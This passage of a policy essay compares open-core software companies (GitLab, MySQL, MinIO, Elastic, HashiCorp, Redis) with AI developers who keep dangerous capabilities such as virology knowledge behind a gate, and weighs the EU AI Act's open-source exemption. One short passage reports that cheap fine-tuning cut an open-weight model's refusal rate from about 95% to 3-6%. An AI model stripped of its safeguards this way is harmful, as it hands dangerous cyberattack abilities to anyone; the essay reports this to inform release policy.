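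Public vetting may be no fairer to foreigners. Since April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases, including dbGaP, which Özcan and colleagues suggest as a model. A government may also want access for its own military or intelligence agencies, and applicants may trust it no more than they trust a company. An independent organisation with members from several countries could avoid some of these problems, but it would need money, technical expertise and developers' cooperation.

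Approving users and monitoring them can be separate jobs. A public or independent body could verify laboratories, publish the criteria and hear appeals, while the developer watches for misuse and suspends accounts in an emergency. Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier already involves the US government in approvals, though without an independent appeal. This division only makes sense for a hosted service. Once a laboratory has its own module or key, the developer can't monitor its use or suspend its access, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the original decision to approve the laboratory.

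## What open-core companies did and how their communities responded

A developer who vets access to the gated part of a system can also change what is in it. People who build on the public part have to trust the developer not to move something they need behind the gate. AI developers haven't run open-core splits for long enough to show how far that trust is justified, but since the 2000s software companies have been choosing, and changing, which parts of their products are open.

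Software users often call any unwelcome change a "rug pull", but the term covers very different decisions. When a company moves a free feature into its paid edition, the feature's users have to pay or do without it. When it relicenses the core, most users keep every feature for free, but some businesses can no longer sell services based on new versions. When it charges for a new feature from the start, users lose nothing they already had.

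### GitLab's twelve promises

GitLab's handbook lists twelve promises about its free edition. The most important for existing users is that the company won't move an open-source feature to a paid tier, whether its own employees or outsiders wrote it. GitLab also promises to release any new feature planned for both editions in both at the same time, publish all its tests for open-source features, and make most of its new features open source.

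The handbook also limits these promises. If GitLab combines features from several tiers into a new feature, it can put that feature in a paid tier. It can also move a paid feature to a more expensive tier, which GitLab's *Clarify open source vs paid features promise on Stewardship page* made explicit. The promises cover only the code that people can install themselves, so GitLab may limit storage, computing or the number of users in a group on its hosted service.

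Some features have moved from paid editions to free ones. GitLab Pages, which lets people publish websites from their projects, was a paid feature until GitLab added it to the free edition.

GitLab's interests conflict most directly with those of its users when an outsider offers a free version of a feature it sells. GitLab then considers twelve questions, including whether the code is good, whether an active fork already contains the feature and whether many customers chose a paid tier because of it. The question about customers gives GitLab a commercial reason to refuse useful work. Deb Bryant of Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, raised this problem with open core at a 2019 conference. By December 2018, GitLab had counted only two such offers, and it described one as poor code and the other as a copy of its proprietary version.

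GitLab (2016) also rejected a suggestion that organisations with more than 1,000 developers should have to buy the paid edition, writing on its blog, "It's all free. Forever." It accepted that the requirement made sense for sales, but not for an open-source product.

The MIT licence on GitLab's core does not bind the company to these promises. It would let GitLab put future versions under stricter terms, and the company can edit its handbook whenever it likes. GitLab once promised that all stages of software development would be available in the free edition, and now promises that each stage will have "some open source features". It may have meant the same thing both times, but the newer wording is easier to satisfy. GitLab is restrained instead by the damage to its reputation if it broke a promise, and by the possibility that users would start a fork.

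The evidence that GitLab has kept its main promise comes largely from GitLab. Outsiders could check, because the code's public history shows when a file enters the paid directory, but nobody seems to have published such an audit. The absence of a well-known fork or revolt is only weak evidence that GitLab kept its word, since one would also expect none if it had moved only features that few people used.

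### MySQL's plan for paid backup features

In 2008, MySQL was planning to charge for new features, though the dispute that followed is often remembered as an attempt to take free ones away. That April, less than two months after Sun Microsystems bought the company, MySQL's managers told partners that some backup features in the next version might go only to paying subscribers. Jeremy Cole, a former employee, blogged about it, and users protested. The Register's *Sun may shut off high-end MySQL features* (2008) reported that some saw a betrayal of MySQL's open-source roots. Others worried that closed features would get less outside testing, leaving customers to pay for unfinished software.

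Marten Mickos, MySQL's former chief executive and by then head of Sun's database group, defended the plan, which he described as an experiment in making a business out of open source when about 90% of MySQL's users paid nothing. The basic backup function would be free under the GPL, and the paid additions might include encryption and drivers for particular storage engines, the components that store the data. Mickos told Mody (2008), in *Closing MySQL*, that the features were for version 6, nearly a year away, and involved no existing code.

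The company gave up the plan within a month. Slashdot's *MySQL Reverses Decision On Closed Source* (2008) quoted MySQL's Kaj Arnö as saying that the encryption and compression features would be open source, and reported that no part of the server would be closed.

It is unclear how much the protests contributed to MySQL's reversal. In *MySQL Is back to Open Source Camp ?*, Zaitsev (2008) hoped that they had helped, but knew that there had also been a lot of discussion inside the company. Mickos had said in April that he made the original decision before the sale to Sun, and that Sun was more likely to push against it. Michael Widenius, MySQL's co-founder, later credited Sun's management with the reversal. According to Widenius (2011), in *Oracle adding close source extensions to MySQL*, a shareholder agreement had guaranteed that the server would stay open source. The agreement expired when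 Sun bought the company, and supporters of open core saw this as an opportunity.

Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and in September 2011 it announced three closed additions to MySQL for paying customers. One was a thread pool, which helps a server handle many connections at once. *State of the MySQL forks* (2011) describes the other two as plugins for checking users' logins on Linux and Windows. These were also new products, but Widenius objected that Oracle had built them on work that outsiders had given to the free edition. For instance, a programmer at Widenius's company had written and contributed the interface that the login plugins used to connect to the server.

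Widenius's complaint about the thread pool was weaker. He traced the thread pool to code contributed by eBay, but a commenter on his post replied that Oracle's was a different one. Widenius corrected some details but maintained that the idea and much of the groundwork had come from eBay. Another commenter pointed out that nobody outside Oracle could settle the matter because the new code was closed.

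Widenius was also developing MariaDB, a competing fork of MySQL that soon offered a way around Oracle's paid additions. The MariaDB project announced that its next release would include an open-source plugin for Linux logins, that a Windows plugin would follow before Christmas, and that version 5.5 would include a thread pool. Oracle couldn't prevent this by keeping its own code secret, because a competent rival could write the same features for a program that worked in almost the same way.

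### MinIO removes the administration pages

MinIO removed features that people were already using. Its program stores large numbers of files and accepts the same commands as Amazon's S3 storage service, so a business can run its own version of S3. In March 2025, MinIO's co-founder Harshavardhana proposed to "simplify" the free edition's web interface. The change removed the pages for managing access policies, monitoring the system and controlling copying between sites. Jander (2025), in *MinIO Faces Fallout for Stripping Functions from Open Source Version*, reports that administrators could still do these jobs by typing commands. To do them in a browser, they needed the enterprise edition, which started at $96,000 a year for up to 400 terabytes.

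Harshavardhana said that a whole team worked on the interface and that it was hard to duplicate their work for a free edition. MinIO's chief executive, AB Periasamy, added that leaving unmaintained code in place would be a security risk. He thought the community understood this, since developers needed a programming interface, not a web page. Many users evidently disagreed. One complained on GitHub that the company had "deleted all the functionality and left us with just an annoying popup".

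The removal turned out to be the start of a longer withdrawal. It's FOSS's *MinIO Is Done With Open Source, What Are Your Options?* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date | What MinIO did |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Released the version without the administration pages, which also dropped logins through outside identity systems |
| October 2025 | Stopped publishing ready-to-run copies of the free edition, so users had to build it from source |
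| December 2025 | Put the free edition into maintenance mode, with no new features |
| February 2026 | Archived the code, which made it read-only, then briefly reopened it |
| April 2026 | Archived the code again |

MinIO made the October change in the same month that a security flaw was disclosed, so users who wanted the fix had to compile the program themselves. After December, MinIO would consider security fixes only case by case, according to InfoQ's *MinIO GitHub Repository in Maintenance Mode* (2025). MinIO now tells visitors to the archived project that it no longer maintains the code, and directs them to its commercial product, AIStor. One edition of AIStor is free but not open source.

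MinIO did all this while keeping the free edition under the same licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). The AGPL is a version of the GPL that also requires anyone who offers a modified program over a network to share its source code. An open-source licence lets people keep using and changing the code they have, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep any feature in the next version, fix flaws or release another version at all. Linuxiac's *Is It Still Open Source?* asked whether MinIO was now open source only "on paper".

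Users talked about moving to other storage programs, such as Ceph, Garage and SeaweedFS, and rivals advertised to them. InfoQ found that no fork had become widely used by December 2025. By then, one programmer had started maintaining a fork because MinIO was part of a database package he produced. His project, now called SILO, restored the administration pages by returning one component to its previous version. This took little work, which casts doubt on whether MinIO had to delete the pages, although MinIO's complaint was about the ongoing work of maintaining them, which the fork's maintainer now has to do.

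SILO's maintainer relies heavily on AI. For a security release in April 2026, OpenAI's Codex drafted each fix and Anthropic's Claude Code checked it for weaknesses, and the two tools repeated these steps until their assessments agreed. The maintainer reviewed the changes, ran tests and decided what to include, but wrote none of the code. By late October, the fork had accumulated 604 commits (recorded sets of changes) in just over a year, including fixes for seven publicly listed security flaws disclosed after MinIO's last free release.

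These figures come from the maintainer and measure effort rather than use. In April, the fork had about 1,300 GitHub stars, which are roughly like bookmarks, while the abandoned original has more than 61,000. Stars are a poor measure of current use because people seldom remove them. Still, most of MinIO's former audience had apparently not noticed the fork or had gone elsewhere. If AI keeps making maintenance easier, companies that abandon their core may more often face a working fork, though businesses may hesitate to store important data with a project that depends on one person.

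### Three changes of licence

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis kept offering their free features at no charge but restricted what other companies could do with the code. Foster (2024) studied all three in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*.

| Program | What it is for | Old licence | New terms | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Searching large amounts of data | Apache 2.0 | Server Side Public License (SSPL) or Elastic License, February 2021 | OpenSearch, started by Amazon in April 2021 |
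| Terraform | Setting up servers and other infrastructure from written instructions | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | Business Source License, August 2023 | OpenTofu, started under the Linux Foundation in August 2023 |
| Redis | Keeping data in memory for fast access | BSD | Redis Source Available License or SSPL, March 2024 | Valkey, started under the Linux Foundation in March 2024 |

None of the new licences counted as open source. The SSPL, for example, lets a company use and modify the program freely, but a company that sells the program as a service must also publish the software it uses to manage that service. For a large cloud provider, this could mean publishing much of the system that runs its business.

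Each company argued that others were profiting from its work. A cloud provider can take an open-source program, run it on its own machines and charge customers for access, without paying the developer. Elastic argued in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that this diverted money it would have reinvested in the product. It also accused others of misusing its trademarks and taking "inspiration" from its proprietary code. A Redis spokesperson made a similar case in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, and described a large American company that had just discovered that it had been paying Google for Redis for years.

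Elastic expected little disruption for ordinary users because it wasn't changing which features were free, and more than 90% of new downloads were already of an edition covered by the Elastic License. That edition included proprietary features that Elastic gave away but did not let cloud providers sell. Someone using it to search a company's documents could continue as before.

Critics objected that the companies had changed the terms after people had contributed code and built businesses under the old ones. The Open Source Initiative accused Elastic of having "abandoned their original dedication to the open source community". *Righteous Expedient Wrong* (2021) quotes and disputes this charge. Foster considers the title of Elastic's announcement, "doubling down on open", misleading because the company was adopting a licence that wasn't open source.

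In 2018, Redis promised in a blog post that its core program would always stay under the BSD licence, and it broke that promise less than six years later. GitLab's promises are more detailed, but they also depend on the company's continued willingness to keep them.

Before forking HashiCorp's program, users asked the company to return to an open-source licence through the OpenTofu Manifesto, which more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed. HashiCorp did not, and the fork began 15 days after the relicensing. Redis's critics announced their fork, Valkey, eight days after Redis changed its licence. In both cases, the last open version was still available to copy.

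### Who wrote the code before and after

Foster works at CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that develops ways to measure the health of open-source communities. The study counted commits to each program's main repository and identified contributors' employers from profiles, email addresses and online searches. Identifying employers takes a lot of manual work, so the analysis concentrates on regular contributors, those with at least ten commits to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch in the period, or at least five to one of the other programs.

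| Program and period | Regular contributors employed by the company | Regular contributors from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before relicensing | 67 people, 92% of commits | 3 people, 1% of commits |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 people, 91% | 2 people, 1% |
| Terraform, year before | 21 people, 82% | 2 people, 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 people, 91% | 2 people, 1% |
| Redis, year before | 6 people, 28% | 12 people, 54% |
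| Redis, six months after | 7 people, 74% | None |

Relicensing hardly affected the regular contributors to Elasticsearch or Terraform, because almost all of them already worked for the company behind the project. Occasional contributors made the remaining commits, and Terraform may have lost some of their help. Their share of its commits fell from about 17% in the year before the change to 8% in the year after, or from roughly 200 commits to 140. However, Foster did not trace most of these people's employers, so some of them may have worked for HashiCorp.

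Redis lost every regular outside contributor. They worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, and had made nearly twice as many commits as Redis's own employees. The employees had added more lines of code, though a few very large changes inflated that figure.

Elastic had reason to complain that others contributed little, since regular outside contributors wrote less than 1% of the lines added to its main program. The complaint fits Redis less well, because Amazon, one of the two companies Redis's spokesperson named, employed some of the people improving the program. However, Amazon's code doesn't bring in money for Redis's wages, and a company can receive plenty of contributions and still lose customers to the contributors.

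For the same reason, the critics' argument that contributors had their terms changed is strongest for Redis. For Elasticsearch and Terraform, it applies to far fewer people who had recently contributed code, and the people most affected were users and businesses that had built on the code. But Foster points out that commits leave out planning, design and community work, and the study covers only the main repository in the year before each change. An outsider who spent years answering other users' questions about Terraform would not appear in the table.

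### Who staffed the forks

The three forks started with very different amounts of experience with the original code. Valkey had 29 regular contributors from 10 organisations in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. OpenTofu had 31 from 11 organisations in its first year, but none had contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Only nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in its last open-source year later worked on OpenSearch, including a former Elastic employee who had joined Amazon.

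Foster concludes that the forks had more organisational diversity than the original programs, especially the two that began under a foundation. That diversity matters for trust because one company can't easily relicense a program that several companies develop under a neutral owner. In InfoQ's report on MinIO, the engineer Alexey Minin goes further and calls foundation projects "immune" to such changes.

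A foundation doesn't guarantee that the work is evenly spread. Spacelift employees wrote 55% of the lines added to OpenTofu, and Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr together wrote about 80%. If Spacelift stopped contributing, OpenTofu would keep its licence but might lose most of its programmers. Google employees appear to have added 41% of the lines at Valkey, but most of those came from two formatting changes. Amazon contributed the most commits.

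OpenSearch became less dependent on Amazon, its founder, but was still mostly Amazon's project. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the lines added in the first year and 63% in the year to September 2024, when Amazon transferred the project to the Linux Foundation. By then, six regular contributors came from outside Amazon, up from two. Amazon controlled OpenSearch in its early years, so users who had left Elastic because one company controlled Elasticsearch were again using a program controlled by a single company.

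Foster's data end in September 2024, when Valkey was six months old, and don't include how many people used each program. The number of contributors can be a misleading measure of adoption, because a fork can attract many programmers from a few large cloud companies while ordinary businesses stay with the original. A fork with few programmers might also have many satisfied users.

### Whether relicensing made money

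Investors' pressure for higher returns was probably behind many of these decisions. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined whether relicensing had affected the finances of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, all of which were publicly traded. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, left out private companies such as Redis because they rarely publish their results.

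RedMonk plotted each company's revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of the new licence. Revenue rose after the change, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value grew enormously, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was profitable when RedMonk published the analysis in August 2024.

This is reasonable evidence against a large, obvious gain, but it can't show that relicensing had no effect. If cloud providers had been about to take many of Elastic's customers, steady growth might mean that the new licence prevented a decline. RedMonk acknowledges that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, and that other business decisions and the wider economy also affected the results. There is no comparison for Confluent, which changed its licence in 2018 but didn't go public until 2021. HashiCorp had been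 under its new licence for only about a year. RedMonk also discloses that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp were its clients, though its findings don't flatter them.

MongoDB became far more valuable after a licence change that critics disliked, so its case offers little support for the idea that users punish a company financially for such changes. Many customers may not have minded the new licence, or may have found it too expensive to move their data to another database.

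### Elastic and Redis return to open source

In August 2024, Elastic added the AGPL as a third license option for Elasticsearch, which made the program open source again. Its founder, Shay Banon, denied that the 2021 license change had been a mistake. In the announcement, Elastic called that change painful but successful. It had expected a fork, and once Amazon sold OpenSearch under a different name, customers were less likely to confuse the two companies' services. Banon wrote that Elastic's partnership with Amazon was "stronger than ever".

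On this account, the fork helped solve Elastic's problem, because Amazon stopped selling a product called Elasticsearch. But a company has good reason to describe an expensive dispute as a success, and Elastic gave no figures for customers gained or lost. It may also have returned to open source partly to win people back from OpenSearch, which Amazon transferred to the Linux Foundation 18 days after Elastic's return.

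Redis followed by adding an open-source licence in May 2025, just over a year after it had adopted restrictive terms. Its chief executive was more contrite, publicly admitting that those terms had damaged the company's relationship with its community.

Neither company returned to its original licence. The Apache and BSD licences had let anyone build the code into a closed product, while the AGPL requires a business that offers a modified version as a service to publish its changes. The AGPL is more permissive than the SSPL because it doesn't cover the separate software a provider uses to manage the service. A cloud provider that objected to the SSPL could now use Elasticsearch again, but by then Amazon had spent more than three years developing an alternative.

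Reactions to Elastic's return to open source were mixed. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, called it "great news" in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*, but others in the industry doubted that the company could regain the community's trust. Contributor numbers may not show whether it did, because Elasticsearch had so few outside contributors to lose. Redis would be a better test. If the twelve people who left, or others like them, started contributing again, that would suggest that some trust had returned, though their employers might prefer to keep them on Valkey.

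### Quiet cases and missing measurements

The disputes that people write about are unrepresentative of what open-core companies do. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. Only five sustained forks had resulted, two from Elastic's decisions, two from HashiCorp's and one from a third company's. Foster chose the case studies because they had led to forks, so they can show how forks develop but not how likely one is.

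Cockroach Labs tightened the terms of its database, CockroachDB, twice. Jander recounts that it restricted commercial use in 2019 and announced in late 2024 that it would stop offering a free core edition. Its full edition became free for students, universities and companies with less than $10 million in revenue, while larger companies had to pay. Neither change led to a fork on Foster's list, perhaps because users considered the terms fair or lacked the money and expertise to maintain a database themselves.

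Companies that never change which features they charge for attract even less attention. GitLab is well documented mainly because it writes so much about itself. A smaller company that has charged for the same few features for ten years gives journalists nothing to report, and researchers who look for forks won't find it. We therefore can't use the record to estimate what share of open-core companies eventually betray their users' trust.

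Trust is also hard to infer from what people do. Amazon's employees stopped contributing to Redis after the new licence restricted Amazon's ability to sell the program, so they may have been following their employer's interests rather than expressing distrust. A hospital that still runs a relicensed database may have no confidence in the company but lack the staff to move its records.

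## How far the software record applies to AI

The history of open-core software is good evidence about AI only where the two businesses work alike. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, warns against applying arguments for open-source software to AI unchanged, because nobody can recall published weights and users can easily remove the safeguards. Other differences affect how a developer and its users are likely to treat each other, and these can make the software companies' history a better or worse guide than it first appears.

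### What outsiders contribute

When Redis changed its licence, it lost twelve regular outside contributors who had made more than half of its commits. AI developers have few such contributors. A programmer can fix one line of a database's code and send the fix to the company, but fine-tuning a model produces a separate version of it. Developers have no routine way to combine thousands of these versions into a better successor.

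Outsiders who build on published models mostly do so for themselves. Brooks reported in August 2025 that people had shared over 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. The original developers do benefit from outside work. Muse Spark Open ran from its first day on vLLM and llama.cpp, programs that outsiders maintain, and researchers who study published weights find weaknesses that the developer missed. But this work doesn't become part of the developer's weights, so the people who do it can't claim to be co-authors of the model and object to a new licence on that basis.

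The complaint against Redis and MySQL, that a company had taken people's work and then changed the terms, is therefore much weaker against an AI developer. Elasticsearch and Terraform are closer parallels, because the new terms mainly affected people who had built on the code. A business that has spent months adapting Llama to its own documents has the same kind of grievance if Meta closes its next model.

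### What a fork costs

Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but a copy goes out of date. A software fork remains useful as long as someone fixes its flaws, and one programmer with AI tools has kept a fork of MinIO going. Small corrections can't keep a model current, because newer models have more knowledge and better reasoning. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating that run would cost about $4.2 million, excluding data, staff and failed attempts. Even when it was released, gpt-oss was behind the frontier.

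Continuing to train published weights is cheaper than training a base model from scratch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. When it set this threshold in July 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to reach it. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on base weights from Moonshot AI. It avoided the cost of training a base model but depends on Moonshot or a rival to publish the next one.

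OpenTofu and Valkey therefore give too hopeful a picture of what users could do if an AI developer stopped publishing. The threat of a fork would give an AI developer less reason to keep its promises than it gives GitLab. Restoring a single withheld part can take far fewer resources, as it did with Chameleon's image output, but it doesn't give users a successor to the model.

### Where users go instead

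Users who can't maintain a fork can switch to another supplier. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing it at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), citing the committees' findings, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads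 from the leading site for open models.

These figures are evidence of demand, but not necessarily of trust. The chairmen attribute the adoption to low prices, easy customisation and competitive performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery as saying that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Download counts measure even demand only roughly, since one engineer may download a model ten times and another may try it once and delete it.

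Open weights also reduce how much a user has to trust the developer. Airbnb doesn't have to rely on Alibaba's privacy promises if its customers' messages never leave servers in the United States, but it still has to worry about how the model behaves. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

The published accounts of the investigation don't suggest that these companies rejected American models because a developer had withheld something. Customer support and food delivery don't require knowledge of virology. A likelier reason is that American developers had published few strong models. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two announcements in mid-October, Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, Chinese companies would have had more than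 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. The announcements roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. An American model without virology knowledge could probably win customers like Airbnb if it were good and cheap enough.

Changing models can also be easier than changing databases. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one embedded in a larger system might take six months. An AI developer that restricts access to a popular ability could therefore lose users quickly, so MongoDB's success after an unpopular licence change is weaker evidence about AI.

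### Checking what the developer withheld

Anyone can read GitLab's paid code and see from the project's history when a file moved into the paid directory. An outsider can test a model whose weights are published but can't see from the weights what the developer removed. As Brooks points out, auditors can probe an open model for hidden faults before a business relies on it, but they can't probe the private version, so they can't judge whether it is dangerous enough to justify the split.

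Even basic facts about a model can stay hidden. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned about its Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified it. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list for buyers the models in a product and where they came from. A developer could publish a similar list for a split release, stating which subjects it removed, how it removed them and what tests it ran afterwards.

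Redis broke its promise in public, and its critics announced a fork eight days later. An AI developer could break a promise without anyone noticing. For instance, it might extend a filter for dangerous virology to cover profitable work on ordinary drugs, and users might blame the model's poor answers on its size. Because such breaches could be harder to detect, the promises that software companies broke are stronger evidence for caution about AI. GitLab's apparently good record is less reassuring, since outsiders could easily have caught it breaking its promises.

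### The charge that safety is a pretext

Open-core software companies withheld features mainly to earn money, and they usually admitted it. If AI developers have the same motive but cite safety instead, the software record applies to them more strongly, and users should expect them to decide what to release based on revenue.

Brooks argues that by August 2025 OpenAI and Meta had converged on an unspoken rule of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping frontier models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5. Meta had once called open source a way to "control our own destiny", but now cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its best models. Brooks objects that the evidence for such concerns is thin, and that nobody would accept restrictions on groceries or electricity on such thin evidence. He calls everyone else's resulting dependence on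 a few companies "digital feudalism".

He also writes that these choices "aren't just commercial", so he is mostly accusing developers of acting on weak evidence, which they could do sincerely.

In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, written in April 2026 just before Meta released Muse Spark, Siegler said that the big developers all keep their key work proprietary and use "the blanket of safety" as the rationale. He attributed Meta's change of course to commercial competition, because Chinese companies seemed to have used Llama to build competing models. But he also called the safety rationale "undoubtedly at least partially legitimate".

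The developers Osmani quotes in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1* sound more disappointed than suspicious. One had built on Llama's central place in open-source AI and hadn't expected the scene to change very quickly, "and then it did". Another thought Meta had made a major mistake but could still fix it. Osmani considered the decision defensible given the competitive, regulatory and safety pressures Meta faced, and suggested publishing a slightly weaker model alongside the closed one. Meta did roughly that three months later. One sympathetic writer chose these few comments, so we can't infer from them how most developers felt.

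### Why a convenient reason can be true

Withholding a dangerous capability can protect the public and also profit the AI developer. Meta found in April that Muse Spark did better on practical virology questions than the open-weight models in its comparison. That result doesn't depend on whether closing the model also suited Meta's business.

The House committees describe a similar case in cybersecurity. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The developer has an interest in portraying a Chinese competitor as dangerous, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, also identified the model as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. Bot Mutiny adds that an estimated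 $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The case supports the claim that such capabilities are dangerous, but it also shows how quickly a reason for withholding them can stop applying. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. After Zhipu's release, keeping a model of that level closed could prevent much less misuse.

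A developer's safety reasons for keeping part of an AI system proprietary need more checking when the developer also profits from doing so. Such a developer has little incentive to look for evidence that it is being too cautious, so even if it is sincere, it may withhold too much for too long. Even without knowing its motives, outsiders can check whether the danger is real and whether the restriction matches it.

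Published release criteria help if the developer writes them before it knows how its model scores. If a company promises to publish any model that scores below a stated level on a particular virology test, and then withholds one that qualifies, outsiders can ask why. CFG points out that the industry has no common standard for release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. For Muse Spark Open, Meta chose the thresholds, ran the evaluation and announced the result.

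Outside testing would make such a claim more credible. Brooks would accept a rule that frontier developers must obtain independent evaluations before a release, share the findings with government institutes and document how they reached their decision. He proposes this as an alternative to restricting open models, but readers could use the same documents to identify an unjustified restriction. The testers would need the complete model with its safeguards off, because testing the public version can't establish what the developer is holding back.

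The commercial case for withholding part of a system lasts as long as customers will pay for it, but the safety case weakens once anyone can download the same ability elsewhere. A developer could help show which reason is behind a restriction by promising to reconsider it after six months, or as soon as an open model matches the withheld capability. If it then kept the restriction, it would have to explain why. The safety case for withholding Mistral's voice encoder would probably have failed such a review from the start, because of Alibaba's earlier release.

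The terms of access can also indicate why a developer restricts a model. A restriction meant to prevent harm should depend on what people could do with the model. The AlphaFold 3 restrictions that scientists protested depended partly on whether the work was commercial, which suggests a partly commercial motive. Anthropic's equal prices for Mythos and Fable are evidence against such a motive.

The software record is weaker evidence about a developer that accepts checks like these, because companies such as MySQL and MinIO could not cite danger as a reason to keep parts proprietary and made no such commitments. The record is still a reasonable guide to what a developer that only makes promises might do when it is short of money.

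### Moving a part to the open side

Software companies have sometimes opened parts they used to sell, as GitLab did with Pages and Elastic did with its basic security features. If they regret it, they can leave the feature out of later versions and lose only some sales. An AI developer that publishes a virology module can't undo any harm by removing it from the next release. It therefore has good reason to wait longer than a software company, and a long delay is weaker evidence of bad faith than it would be in software.

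But safety can also be a reason to open a part that still makes money, for example when defenders have fixed the weaknesses that a model could exploit, or when several other companies have published the same ability. Meta's move from a closed Muse Spark in April to open weights in October is the closest example so far.

Competition may explain Meta's decision just as well. Lambert observes that Meta released its weights while Reflection and Mistral had only announced their models' scores. Elastic also had commercial reasons to return to open source, including competition from a fork. The software record is therefore fairly good evidence that competition can push a company to open what it had closed, but much weaker evidence about when opening a dangerous capability would be safe.

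The technical method also limits what a developer can open later. A developer can publish a separate filter, module or adapter, or the key to a tiered model, at any time. But if it filtered its training data and never trained a fuller version, it would have to do more training before it had anything to release.

### Whether a split release may call itself open

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, people must be able to use it for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must provide the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't have to publish all the data. The Initiative argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that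 a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) calls the data requirements contentious and says the definition's main value is in making clear what is not open source.

The same requirements apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights. A developer could therefore call a public model open source while keeping a more capable one private, but it would have to publish the code for any data filter and describe how it had filtered the data. For a virology filter, that would include the search terms. The definition doesn't require a developer to supply filters or monitoring, so weights released without them can still qualify. A buyer therefore can't judge from an open-source label whether a model is safe to deploy.

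The definition would cause particular trouble for GRAM because virology text helps train the public core as well as the private module. The developer would have to describe that text and publish the code that used it, and someone with enough money could then train the module too. The adapter method avoids this because the core never learns from the virology text. A tiered model would probably fail the definition, since people need the developer's permission, in the form of a key, to use everything in the weights.

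Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can be exempt from three duties if the model meets the Act's own test for open source: preparing technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to businesses that build on the model and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the exemption, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

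The exemption requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use must be public. The training code doesn't have to be public. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission allows the licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. It also allows reasonable security checks on users, as long as these don't unfairly exclude people, for example by country of origin.

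The payment rules suit open core better than dual licensing. A provider loses the exemption if it gives the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if it charges users above a certain size. It can keep the exemption while selling an optional "premium" version with advanced features, provided the public model remains free to use. The table applies both tests to several kinds of release, assuming the model poses no systemic risk.

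| Release | Open Source AI Definition | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under a permissive licence, without training code or data information | Fails | Can qualify |
| Fully documented public model, with a more capable version sold separately | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| Public weights whose licence bans specific dangerous uses | Fails | Can qualify if the ban is proportionate |
| Weights that are free for research but not for business | Fails | Fails |

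A paid safety filter is a less certain case. The Commission treats a paid service as a charge for the model if the service is tied to the model or its security and the model would not work or be accessible without it. Weights usually run without a filter, so selling a filter separately would probably be allowed. Requiring personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and makes no money from it. A developer that vets downloaders therefore couldn't reuse their applications for marketing.

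The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are individual calculations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

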